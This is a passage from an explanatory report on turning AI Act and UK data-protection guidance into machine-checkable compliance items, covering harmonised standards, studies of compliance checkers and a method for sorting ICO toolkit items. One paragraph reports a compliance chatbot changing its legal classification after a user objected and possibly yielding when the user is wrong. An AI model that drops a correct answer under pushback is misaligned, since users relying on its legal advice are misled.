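Legislation can give guidance more weight. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must take into account a provider's commitments under the code of practice for general-purpose models when it sets a fine. In Britain, section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018 similarly requires the ICO and the courts to take into account relevant provisions of the ICO's statutory codes, such as its code on children's data. The ICO's AI toolkit is not a statutory code, so this requirement does not cover it.

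**Codes and certification.** Under Article 24(3) of the GDPR, a controller may use an approved code of conduct or certification as "an element by which to demonstrate compliance". Article 83 makes both a factor in setting fines. One such certification is Europrivacy, whose criteria the EDPB approved in October 2022 as the first European data protection seal. An accredited body has to examine the processing before awarding the seal, so a company cannot award it to itself by answering questions. A certificate lasts at most three years and, under Article 42(4), does not reduce the controller's responsibility for complying with the GDPR.

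A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that believes the company has broken the law must show why following the standard was not enough. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*).

The presumption depends on publication in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC write the standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the text accurately reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the first AI Act standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. The standard gained its legal status on 14 October, after the Commission had published Implementing Decision 2026/2274. A company that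 followed the standard in September did not yet have the presumption, even though it did the same work as one that followed it in November. CEN-CENELEC's July announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), already calls the standard "harmonized", so a programmer should take the date from the Official Journal.

It is also unclear whether following EN 18286 gives a company a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC presents the standard as a route to compliance with that article. But for high-risk systems, the quoted text of Article 40 ties the presumption to "Section 2" of the chapter, which contains Articles 8 to 15, and Article 17 is in Section 3. Read literally, the presumption does not cover the one article the standard was written for. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this,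 and an authority would probably give the company credit for following the standard anyway. Still, an encoder should check the Commission's decision before writing "EN 18286 followed, therefore Article 17 presumed met".

The other standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. The service describes the code of practice as comparable to harmonised standards, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes some of the delay to AI's random behaviour, its dependence on data and immature evaluation methods. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission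 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters more for these standards than for an ordinary engineering document because they change what an authority has to prove.

**Statutory defences.** Texas goes furthest. Its AI provisions, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, took effect on 1 January 2026 and free a company from liability under them if it meets certain conditions. Two law firms describe those conditions differently. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the company must discover the violation itself, and compliance with a recognised framework matters only if it does so through a risk review. In Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, substantial compliance with a recognised framework, such as NIST's profile for generative AI, is enough by itself. The two readings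 give two encodings:

narrow defence = company discovers the violation through (feedback OR testing OR state guidelines OR (risk review AND framework compliance))

broad defence = company discovers the violation through (feedback OR testing OR state guidelines) OR framework compliance

A company that follows the NIST profile but first hears of its violation from the state attorney general has a defence only under the broad reading. The narrow reading is probably right, since the broad one would excuse a company that had good paperwork but never looked for problems. The narrow reading is also safer to encode. Neither reading can be checked entirely by machine, because someone has to judge whether the company "substantially complies" with the framework.

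Colorado's 2024 AI Act also contained affirmative defences, which a defendant has to prove, but the Act will never take effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) report that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and has no such defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). A compliance program that still offers the Colorado defence is therefore out of date. Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks companies lose little without the defences, because the new duties are clearer and leave less need for "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks".

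### Simple answers to complicated law

Most users of official tools have none of these protections. The American legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky have studied these users' position in the most detail. From 2019 through 2023, they examined the online tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law to the public (Blank and Osofsky 2025, *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*). They also interviewed officials and wrote a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

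The tools work much like the AI Act checkers. A user enters some facts, and the program uses them to choose a prewritten text, as the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*. Agency staff therefore decide in advance how much of the law each kind of user will see. Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Simplexity*, use that word for a frequent result, in which the government explains the law in simple terms without pointing out the underlying complexity or changing the law to remove it. The German regulator's list of four exemptions is arguably an example, since a business that reads it has no way of knowing that the test is disputed.

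*Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky's summary of their findings in The Regulatory Review, reports that the federal tools gave users little information about the underlying law and few or no warnings that they could not legally rely on the answers. No federal agency published an archive of changes to its tools, and officials showed little concern about reliance. Blank and Osofsky fear a widening gap between people who can pay for a lawyer and people who have only the tool. The Commission's checker links to the articles and has a disclaimer, but it has no public archive either.

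American courts offer little help to people who relied on a wrong official answer. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an old rule and an outdated form. He relied on their advice and lost six months of payments, and the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay because the statute did not allow it. More people may soon depend on automated answers. *Automating Federal Agencies*, by Blank and Osofsky, discusses a Trump administration proposal to replace many agency workers with systems such as chatbots, which could answer millions of families' questions about student loans.

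Regulators have good reasons for their disclaimers. If every answer bound them, their lawyers would have to approve every path through a questionnaire, and many tools would never be released. An agency also cannot change a statute by publishing a web page, because courts make the final decision on what the law means. A review on the legal website Jotwell says that people want agencies to share their views of the law but worry that agencies will use informal guidance to avoid rulemaking procedures. Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Conclusion*, accept a trade-off between stating the law accurately and making it understandable. Binding answers could also harm other people. If a wrong answer from the checker made the sorting software lawful, rejected applicants would lose their protection because of a mistake they had no part in.

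These arguments are stronger for liability than for fines. A regulator could let the courts interpret the law and still promise not to fine anyone who answered its questions truthfully and followed the result. Applicants would keep their legal claims, and the regulator could correct the tool. The European Commission makes no such promise in its notice. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) recommends reforms in five areas, including reliance and disclaimers.

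### What an encoding inherits

An encoding has at most the authority of its source. Even a perfect translation of the Compliance Checker into code is still information with a disclaimer, and a translation with mistakes has even less authority. The same limit applies to sources higher in the table. A company gets the presumption of conformity by conforming to EN 18286 itself, so a program that overlooks a clause can report success to a company that lacks the presumption for what that clause covers.

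Each encoded item should therefore cite the legal provision as well as the tool. A record for one item on human oversight might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | People can halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure |
| Provision | AI Act, Article 14, with the date of the version used |
| Tool | AESIA's checklist on human oversight, 10 December 2025 |
| Legal effect of the tool | Introductory support, not binding |
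| Encoding | documentation names a stop procedure AND a test log shows that it worked |
| Added by the encoder | The test log |

Each item cites a legal provision because the law prevails when it differs from the tool. After an amendment such as the Digital Omnibus, a program can list every item that cites a changed article so that a person can review those first. Each item also cites the tool to show whose interpretation the company followed, which may matter if the company has to argue that it acted in good faith. The company should keep a dated copy of the tool, since the regulator may not have that version online when an investigation starts.

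The last row prevents a different mistake. In this example, the programmer added the test log as convenient proof that the stop button works. A company without a log may have shown this in another way, so the program should report "unknown" rather than a breach of Article 14. When the result is favourable, the program should report "No failures found against AESIA's checklist of 10 December 2025", which the company can defend, rather than "complies with the AI Act", because neither the checklist nor the program has the authority to decide that.

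## How the questionnaires perform in use

A checker without legal force can still help a company if its answers are usually right. Three groups of researchers have tested such tools for the AI Act, but none measured how often the answers are right under the Act as adopted. They found that the tools classify systems more readily than they explain the duties that follow. The classification also depends on legal judgements that users have to make when they fill in the form.

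### What twelve checkers cover

Tao and colleagues began with 45 checkers and kept 12 that were publicly available, reasonably popular, based on the final text of the Act and able to assess a system. Six are branching questionnaires like the Commission's, two have a fixed list of questions, and two are chatbots. The remaining two analyse technical material. One compares a model's documentation with the Act, and the other, COMPL-AI, runs benchmarks on language models.

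The researchers picked 18 articles of the Act and recorded which ones each tool's questions or results covered. The table lists some of the most important articles and how many tools covered each.

| Article | Branching questionnaires (6) | Fixed questionnaires (2) | Chatbots (2) | Technical tools (2) | All (12) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 and 6: prohibited and high-risk systems (each) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
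| 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14: risk management, data, documentation, transparency, oversight (each) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 12: automatic records | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 16: providers' duties | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 26: deployers' duties | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 27: fundamental rights assessment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A few questions can place a system in a risk class, but Articles 9 to 15 require evidence about data, logs and tests. None of the branching questionnaires, including the Commission's, covered any of those seven articles. The company with the sorting software could complete all eight questionnaires without learning that Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

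These counts are only a rough guide to quality. The chatbots do well partly because they can mention almost any article on request, and a tool designed only to classify systems needs to give only the risk class. The choice of test cases may also have affected the counts. For example, the Commission's checker got no credit for Article 26, but none of the six scenarios involved a deployer of a high-risk system, so the researchers may never have reached the page that lists such a deployer's duties.

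It is also unclear which version of the Commission's checker they saw. They inspected their initial pool in September 2025 and must have added the Commission's checker later, because it opened on 8 October. They cite it as "2025", without a version number or test date. The Commission calls it "an ongoing project", and a correction can change what users see. For instance, until July 2025 the checker on artificialintelligenceact.eu showed importers and distributors a list of obligations even if their system was not high-risk. The results for the Commission's checker may therefore describe an outdated version.

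### Hedged reports with few instructions

With their six imaginary cases and eight questionnaires, Tao and colleagues collected 48 reports. Apart from CV screening, the cases were emotion recognition at work, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. The researchers then applied two measures to the text. One is the share of hedged sentences:

hedge rate = sentences with at least one hedging word ÷ all sentences

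A program searched the reports for 213 words and phrases that signal doubt or conditions, such as "may". The average rate was 0.65, and the rate for the Commission's checker was 0.83. Two standard collections of texts used in research on hedging have rates between 0.13 and 0.23, although those texts serve a different purpose.

Hedged answers can be legally correct, because a questionnaire collects only some of the facts and many duties depend on exceptions. If a checker gave every provider of recruitment software the result that it "must" comply with Articles 9 to 15, the result would be wrong for those that qualify for an exemption.

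But hedging doesn't seem to increase with legal doubt. In the Commission's report on CV screening, where the exemptions matter, 42% of sentences were hedged. In its report on the spam filter, which official materials describe as posing minimal or no risk, every sentence was hedged. Tao and colleagues recommend that a report give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how that fact would change the result. For the CV-screening software, it could say: "This system is high-risk because it profiles applicants. If it does not, check the four exemptions." The second sentence might still count as hedged, so a high rate is a reason to read a report closely but doesn't prove that the report is bad.

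The other measure, "keyword loss of specificity", concerns words such as "must", "should" and "need":

loss = sentences with such a word that give no instruction ÷ all sentences with such a word

The loss is the share of such sentences that don't tell the user what to do. Across all reports, 168 of 220 sentences gave no instruction, a loss of 0.76. The average loss per report was 0.84, and the Commission's checker had a loss of 1 in all six cases. One typical sentence tells the user to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50 but doesn't explain how. By contrast, a non-profit's tool told the firm with emotion recognition to change or limit how it used the system.

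The result depends heavily on what counts as an instruction. If statements of legal duties also count, the loss falls to 0.15, or 33 of the 220 sentences. So when the reports use such words, they usually name a duty but seldom explain how to meet it, which is what a small firm without a lawyer most needs.

### A truthful answer with a wrong result

The TÜV Risk Navigator, a tool from the German testing organisation TÜV, produced the least hedged reports, with a rate of 0.34, and its reports covered more of the expected topics than any other questionnaire's. Yet it also contains the clearest legal error that Tao and colleagues describe. Its list of prohibited practices includes "real-time biometric identification", and any user who indicates that their system involves this immediately gets the result "prohibited".

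The actual ban is much narrower. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, Article 5(1)(h) comes down to these conditions:

prohibited = use of the system AND real-time AND remote AND in a publicly accessible space AND for law enforcement AND NOT strictly necessary for a listed objective

The listed objectives are searching for certain victims and missing persons, preventing serious threats such as a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. Other paragraphs add safeguards such as prior authorisation.

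Suppose a football club uses cameras at its gates to recognise fans it has banned. The club is acting for itself, not for the police, so this prohibition does not apply. But if it answers the TÜV question truthfully, the tool returns "prohibited". The system is probably high-risk, because Annex III covers biometrics, but to reach the questions about high-risk systems the club has to select "none of the practices mentioned", although its cameras do identify people in real time. If the club keeps the completed form as evidence, its records will contain a false answer.

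A checker from another company, trail, asks about "real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement", so the club can truthfully answer "no". Some users would still need to know the Act's definitions. The Act counts activities on behalf of the police as law enforcement, so the club's answer could change if it ran the cameras for them.

The researchers call the TÜV result inaccurate, but they did not set a definitive legal answer for every report because the answer can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. The study therefore cannot show how often any checker is wrong. It does show that a confident report can be wrong, so a low hedge rate is not evidence of accuracy.

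### What practitioners find difficult

Tao and colleagues entered the answers themselves, whereas Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, observed people who had to classify real systems. They built a decision tree of eleven questions, had two legal experts check it, and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven employees applied the tree to their own AI projects over a shared screen while at least two members of the research team watched. The other 67 used it alone. The tool recorded which help texts they opened, and they filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

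Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU product law requires a third-party assessment, more than any other difficulty the researchers report. To answer it, a user has to know which of about twenty laws cover the product and what kind of assessment each requires. An engineer may know this for one product but can hardly be expected to know it for every market where the software might end up.

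The term "safety component", which is part of the same high-risk test, caused trouble in the observed sessions. The AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could apply it to the AI Act and get the wrong result without noticing. That engineer would not ask for help or report any difficulty, so the figure of 21 may understate the problem.

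The law has since changed. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the Omnibus that the old definition was not clear enough for providers to apply. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Components used only for purposes such as convenience or performance do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. One participant's project was software that controls heating and ventilation for comfort. If it were part of a regulated product, the new wording would make its purpose easier to classify, but someone would still have to work out whether a ventilation failure would endanger health and safety.

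Several observed participants also misunderstood the questions about prohibited practices. They thought about how someone might misuse their system, but the questions were about what it was intended to do. For example, the provider of software that detects fights on trains might worry that an employer could use it to monitor staff's emotions. Schnitzer and colleagues blame the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their effects more than types of system.

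After the Omnibus, excluding misuse altogether would also be a mistake. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse under the new bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under the text in Osborne Clarke, the bans can cover an image generator that was never intended for this purpose if users can easily produce such material and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. The decision tree introduces its list of practices with the words "Is your AI system intended to", so the provider of such a generator could truthfully answer "no" and miss a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. Adding the two new practices to the list would not fix this unless the question also changed.

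Among the help texts, participants opened definitions and examples most often. In the questionnaire, participants rated having an expert available highest, but only six of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details. One explanation is that few people needed an expert, but those who did valued one highly. Another is that people who misunderstand a term do not know that they should ask.

The study measured participants' behaviour and confidence but not how accurately they classified systems. The researchers saw some misclassifications in the observed sessions but did not count them, and did not check the 67 unobserved results against a correct classification. Half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool by themselves. All participants came from one company, and the researchers collected the data before the Commission published its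 guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025. The researchers argue that employees working without help from colleagues resemble staff at small firms. The comparison is fair with regard to isolation, but many small firms have nobody with the technical background that most of the observed participants had.

### An earlier test of accuracy

The available accuracy figures are older and concern the 2021 draft of the Act. For *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of whom had a legal background. Each person classified four AI systems using extracts from the draft, then four others using a tree of 20 questions. Half of the eight systems were obvious cases mentioned in the draft, such as a spam filter, and the rest were cases that earlier authors had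 found hard to classify.

On the obvious cases, 21 of 32 answers were correct without the tree (65.6%) and 23 of 32 were correct with it (71.9%). Practice could explain a difference that small, since everyone used the tree second. The researchers did not score the hard cases, because the draft gave no answers to compare responses with.

They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

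| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

On the hard cases, people agreed less when they used the tree. One hard case was a system that detected when truck drivers were tired and played a sound to keep them driving. Some participants classed it as prohibited because they thought it violated the drivers' dignity, while others thought it helped drivers and classed it as high-risk. The tree's first question was whether a system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values. One participant with a legal background asked, "When does it become significant harm?" People who disagreed about that took different branches from the start.

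Participants took longer on average with the tree (103 seconds per case) than without it (96 seconds). Those who did not know the draft were faster with the tree, while those who knew it were slower. This suggests that a questionnaire is most useful to newcomers, who are also the least able to notice when they have misunderstood a question.

### Legal judgement at the input stage

In all three studies, users do much of the legal work before the program applies any logic. They must decide whether a component is a safety component, whether a use counts as law enforcement and whether a harm is significant. These are legal conclusions, but the forms present them as simple facts. The program only follows the branches that match the user's answers, so even a perfect encoding would give wrong results whenever users misunderstood the questions.

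Some mistakes would be easy to catch. Yet Tao and colleagues found no tool among the twelve that explicitly checked whether the answers made sense before using them to reach a legal conclusion. Such a check is called input validation. Suppose the provider of the sorting software states that it ranks applicants by predicted performance, but answers "no" when the form asks about profiling. A simple rule could detect the conflict:

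if the system ranks people by predicted performance AND profiling = "no", then show the definition of profiling and ask again

Another rule could ask a company to reconsider if it calls itself only a deployer but sells the system under its own name.

Validation of this kind finds contradictions, but a consistent set of false answers would pass. Tao and colleagues warn that users may leave out facts, choose vague descriptions or try again until they get a more favourable result. The provider of the sorting software might first describe it as ranking candidates and learn that it is high-risk. The provider could then describe the same software as preparing files for recruiters, answer "no" to profiling and get an exemption. The checker on artificialintelligenceact.eu stores no answers unless the user has the results emailed, which protects privacy but leaves no record of the first attempt.

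Chatbots can be even easier to influence. In one conversation the researchers show, a chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but the chatbot may also change its answer when a user is wrong. The same chatbot gave different classifications for an identical prompt when it ran on GPT-4o and on the newer GPT-5.

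The Act discourages some of this behaviour. A provider that claims one of the exemptions for sensitive uses must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system and show the assessment to authorities on request. The European Parliament and Council simplified the registration in the Omnibus but kept these duties. The duties do not apply to a company that decides that its software is not an AI system, or that its component has no safety function. Those answers can remove just as many obligations and leave no entry in the register.

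Someone who reads a definition and realises that their first answer was wrong should correct it. To help distinguish such corrections from dishonest changes, a company can save every run and record a reason for each answer that removes a duty. A reviewer could then compare those reasons with the instructions for use and the sales material. Participants in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues liked having a text field where they could justify their answers, even though the text did not affect the result.

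A tool could also collect these documents directly, which would make false descriptions harder to maintain. But companies would then have to give confidential information to whoever runs the checker, and Tao and colleagues note that it may be unclear how that information is stored and reused. For a private tool, running the check on the company's own computers would be safer.

### The case for early orientation

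The checkers can still be a good place to start. Latvijas Banka presents the Commission's tool as a way to make an initial assessment. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Get your AI Act together*, calls it "a really helpful starting point" that will not make the key decisions. A free questionnaire can show a small company within minutes that its role matters, that some uses are sensitive, and which articles to read. All 16 participants in the study by Hanif and colleagues, including those with legal training, found the decision tree helpful.

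Questionnaires work best for orientation when the case is clear. A study by the German initiative appliedAI, which artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises, classified 18% of 106 company AI systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left 40% unclear. The study predates the final Act, so the shares may have changed. If they are roughly right, a questionnaire could help many companies quickly, but a large group would still need someone to interpret the law.

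The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A company that wrongly gets a "high-risk" result may pay for legal advice it did not need. If it wrongly gets "no obligations", it may never look at Articles 9 to 15, and the people its system affects lose the protection those articles provide. A company can therefore start preparing on the basis of a "high-risk" result, but someone who knows both the product and the law should review the answers behind a "no obligations" result before the company relies on it.

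## Sorting a tool's items by what could check them

The branching questionnaires can show that the company with the sorting software has duties, but an encoder needs a tool whose items describe evidence to check those duties. The UK's audit framework is a good one to practise on. According to the ICO's *New data protection audit framework launched* (2024), it has nine toolkits, including one on AI, each with a downloadable spreadsheet for tracking progress. Suppose a British employer buys the sorting software and wants a program to work through the AI toolkit.

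The toolkit's governance page and the ICO's *Human review* together list 89 ways to meet the regulator's expectations and 36 further options. Some can be checked with only a date, while others would take an auditor a day of interviews. The ICO does not sort them by how they could be checked, so the encoder has to do it.

### A procedure for each item

1. **Split compound items.** Each item should contain one thing that can be true or false. For example, a controller that relies on its own legitimate interests instead of consent has to weigh them against people's rights. The ICO expects it to complete this assessment before processing starts "and document the decision and the assessment". That makes two items, because a firm could finish the assessment in time and write it up a month later.

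2. **Name the responsible actor.** An earlier toolkit that the ICO wrote for its own auditors often gives separate objectives for the "buyer" and the "builder" of a system. It marks the control on repurposed training data "BUILDER". The published version has no such label, so an employer that only bought the software may wonder whether the control applies to it.

3. **Find the legal provision.** The encoder should read the current article and note whether it requires the measure or the regulator merely expects it. *Human review* has a banner announcing that the Data (Use and Access) Act is in force, yet it still cites the old Article 22.

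4. **State the trigger.** A log of consent matters only if the controller relies on consent. Some items leave the trigger out. The ICO's "Complete a DPIA before starting the processing" has none, although Article 35 requires a DPIA only when the processing is likely to put people at high risk. If the trigger is false, the program should list the item separately and not count it as met.

5. **Name the evidence.** This should be a particular file or system, since "documentation" could mean almost anything. The auditors' toolkit has a column of suggestions. For software changes, they include the product release process, change management logs and records of past patches.

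6. **Assign a kind of check.** If two kinds fit, the item probably needs splitting again.

### Five kinds of check

The easiest items to check concern a recorded fact or number. A program can compare one field with another or with a fixed limit, for example to confirm that an assessment is dated before processing began. The check will pass wrongly if someone backdated the assessment. A person also has to decide what counts as the start of processing, because a pilot with fifty real applicants already involves processing their data.

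Other items require a document with certain content. A program can confirm that the file exists and that every required heading has text below it, but it would also pass a template full of stock phrases or a complete but outdated map of the company's data flows. In *Records of processing and lawful basis*, the ICO expects organisations to consult staff, for instance through surveys, to make sure their picture of the processing is accurate. People therefore have to do most of the work of comparing the document with what the company actually does.

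Items about the AI system's measurable behaviour need a test. The employer can check whether the software can erase someone's data by adding an invented applicant, requesting deletion and searching for what remains. The test would give a false pass if it searched the live database but missed a copy kept for retraining. People have to choose the test cases and any pass mark. The ICO's own audits can go further, by recovering and analysing the AI system itself.

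Records kept over time can show whether an organisation follows a process. If a policy says that reviewers will correct the software, a log of their corrections shows whether they did, and a program can check the log for missing entries and long gaps. But a reviewer who clicks "confirm" on every ranking also produces a log without gaps, and the ICO warned in 2019 that a decision remains solely automated if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. Someone has to reread a sample of the cases and talk to the reviewers. The ICO's auditors have separate columns for documentation, interviews and testing in their working papers, and a program can do little to help with the interviews.

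The remaining kind of item requires a judgement under a standard, expressed in words such as "proportionate" or "appropriate". A program can check that a named person made the judgement, gave reasons and dated it, and can prompt for a new judgement when the facts change. It must not treat this record as proof that the judgement was right.

### Ten items from the ICO's toolkit

The table applies the procedure to ten items from the two pages, in shortened form. It assumes the employer is the controller. The ICO cites the listed UK GDPR articles for the control as a whole, so they don't necessarily require each measure. "Review articles" stands for Articles 5(1)(a), 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g), 15(1)(h) and the old Article 22.

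| Item | Actor | Articles cited | Trigger | Evidence | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a data protection officer or lead to oversee AI systems | Employer | 5(2) | Use of an AI system | Appointment record | Fact |
| Complete the legitimate interests assessment before processing | Employer | 6 | Reliance on legitimate interests | Two dates | Fact |
| State sample size, target accuracy and tolerance in the test plan | Employer | Review articles | Human review of AI decisions | Test plan | Document |
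| Document each lawful basis and its justification in a DPIA | Employer | 5, 6, 9, 10 | Each processing activity | DPIA | Document |
| Be able to erase a person's data permanently on request | Employer, with the software company's help | 12 to 22 | Personal data in the system | Test with an invented applicant | Behaviour |
| Log every change, patch and new version | Software company | 5(1)(f), 5(2) | A change or release | Change log and release system | Process |
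| Log when reviewers override the AI, and why | Employer | Review articles | An override | Override log | Process |
| Audit AI systems periodically | Employer | 5(1)(f), 5(2) | Use of an AI system | Dated audit reports | Process |
| Give reviewers a manageable caseload | Employer | Review articles | Human review of AI decisions | Cases per reviewer, interviews | Judgement |
| Assess whether the processing is targeted and proportionate | Employer | 5, 6, 9, 10 | Each processing activity | Reasoning in the DPIA | Judgement |

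Of the ten items, two concern facts, two concern documents, one concerns behaviour, three concern processes and two concern judgements. These counts only illustrate the method, because a different ten items would give different counts.

The ICO expects only that the test plan contain a target accuracy and a way to check the error rate, so a program that finds both has checked the item in full. The item doesn't require the software to reach the target, and an encoder who adds a test for that should mark it as an addition. The caseload item requires both a count and a judgement. A program can report that a reviewer's daily cases rose from 40 to 400, but someone who knows the work has to decide whether even 40 was manageable.

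The item on software changes splits more cleanly. The ICO expects organisations to log all changes, patches and new versions, including "when and who to", and to keep the history easy to find. One part of this is machine-checkable:

for every version in the release system, the change log has an entry with a date and a list of recipients

The program needs both sources because missing entries can't be detected from the log alone. If version 2.4 appears in the release system but not in the log, the item is not met.

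A person has to check the rest. An entry that reads "various fixes" passes the check even if the update changed how the software ranks applicants with gaps in their CVs. The check also misses changes that bypass the release system, such as an outside supplier's update to a language model that the software uses. "Easy to locate" has no fixed meaning. An encoder could replace it with "within ten minutes", but that limit would be the encoder's own. Another expectation under this control, to investigate "overly-frequent" releases, has the same problem. A program can count the releases, but the ICO gives no limit.

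### Why "unknown" has to be a result

The software company keeps the change log, but Article 5(2) makes the employer, as controller, responsible for demonstrating compliance. Until the company shares the log, the employer's program has nothing to check, so if it could return only "met" or "not met", its result would be a guess.

Some existing tools guess. Lula's *Assessment Results* describes a program that reports each security control as "satisfied" or "not-satisfied" and defaults to "not-satisfied" if it cannot evaluate a check. This is a cautious choice for a server, where an engineer can clear a false alarm in a few minutes. As a statement about legal compliance, "not-satisfied" would be wrong whenever the supplier had complied but was slow to send the log.

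People who fill in questionnaires may guess in the other direction. The company Mvine published its results from the ICO's accountability self-assessment. The results list four possible answers (meeting the expectation, partially meeting it, not meeting it and not relevant), and Mvine chose "likely to be meeting" for all 77 expectations. It may well have been right each time, but none of the four answers would have suited a company that did not know.

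Items with several required parts need a rule for combining the results. An item is "not met" if any part fails, even if others are unknown. It is "unknown" if no part fails but at least one is unknown, and "met" only if every part is met. The program should also give the reason for each "unknown", so that users know whether to request a missing file from the supplier or ask a lawyer about a doubtful trigger.

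A company could misuse this third value, "unknown", by never fetching a log it expects to be embarrassing. Each "unknown" should therefore have an owner and a due date. If nobody can ever resolve it, the employer may be in breach anyway for lack of evidence.

### Optional practice is not a duty

Of the 125 measures on the two pages, 36 (29%) are "options to consider", so a program that encoded every measure as a duty would often be wrong.

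Older versions of a tool make this mistake more likely. The auditors' older version of the toolkit lists consulting buyers before any release as an indicator, alongside the change log, while the published version lists it as an option. A program based on the older text would fail the software company for releasing an urgent security patch before consulting every employer, even though waiting could put applicants' data at risk.

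Even the 89 expectations are not all legal duties. The audit framework extends the ICO's older Accountability Framework, whose measures the ICO's *What is accountability?* describes as the most likely ways to meet its expectations, but "not exhaustive". One expectation in the AI toolkit is to employ an external auditor. Article 5(2) mentions no auditor, and the corresponding control in the auditors' toolkit requires only that the organisation "has considered" a programme of external audit. If the employer has no external auditor, the program should report that the employer did not follow this expectation and ask how else the employer checks its compliance. The program should report a breach only when the provision itself requires the missing measure.

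When the ICO (2023), the data protection regulator, measured itself against its own accountability framework, it found five areas that needed more work, or 1.5% of the criteria. None concerned an explicit legal requirement, and most were matters of good practice. A program that treated every criterion as a legal duty would have reported all five as breaches of data protection law.

Optional measures are still worth recording because they can help a company improve. The template for the ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report* has a section for practice above the benchmark, separate from the table of non-conformities. A program can likewise put optional measures in their own list that does not affect the result.

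### What to record, and in which format

Someone who reads a result a year later needs to know what the program checked, against which text and on what evidence. The ICO's older risk toolkit already has space for the steps taken, the control's owner and status, and the completion date, according to UKAuthority's *ICO unveils AI data protection risk toolkit*. A machine-checkable item needs more detail. The table shows a possible record for the change log and where it would fit in OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language from the US standards institute NIST.

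| Field | Entry | Part of an OSCAL results file |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | ICO AI toolkit, governance page, copy saved on 5 December 2026 | Reviewed controls |
| Provision | UK GDPR, Articles 5(1)(f) and 5(2) | None of its own |
| Status | ICO expectation | None of its own |
| Actor | Employer responsible, software company keeps the log | Roles and parties |
| Evidence | Change log and release list, requested on 1 December | Observation |
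| Result | Unknown, log not yet received | Observation, with no finding yet |
| Date | Checked on 5 December, repeat by 19 December | Assessment log and expiry date |
| Reviewer | Employer's data protection officer | Parties and attestation |

OSCAL suits recording the history of a check. According to NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, an assessment report can be written in XML, JSON or YAML. Software must give the file a new identifier and time stamp whenever the content changes, so other programs can detect the edit. NIST based the format on security reports for FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, and later extended it to continuous monitoring. That origin makes it burdensome for a small firm, because every results file must refer to an assessment plan, which in turn draws on a security plan for the system.

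The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) has terms that OSCAL lacks for the processing itself, its legal basis and the parties' duties. A community group at the web standards body W3C maintains it, but W3C (2024) states that it is not a W3C standard. W3C's *Changelog for DPV 2.2* (2025) counts 9,590 concepts, more than half of them for locations. The GDPR extension has 245 terms and the AI Act extension has 125. Version 2.2 added several terms that this kind of sorting needs, including "recommendation", which distinguishes optional practices from duties. The AI Act terms predate the Digital Omnibus, so anyone encoding the Act has to check them against the amended text.

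The record should also include the vocabulary's version. Until version 2.2, the term for unknown lawfulness was misspelt "LawfulnessUnkown", and correcting it changed the term's identifier. A program that searches old records for the new spelling would miss all their unknown results.

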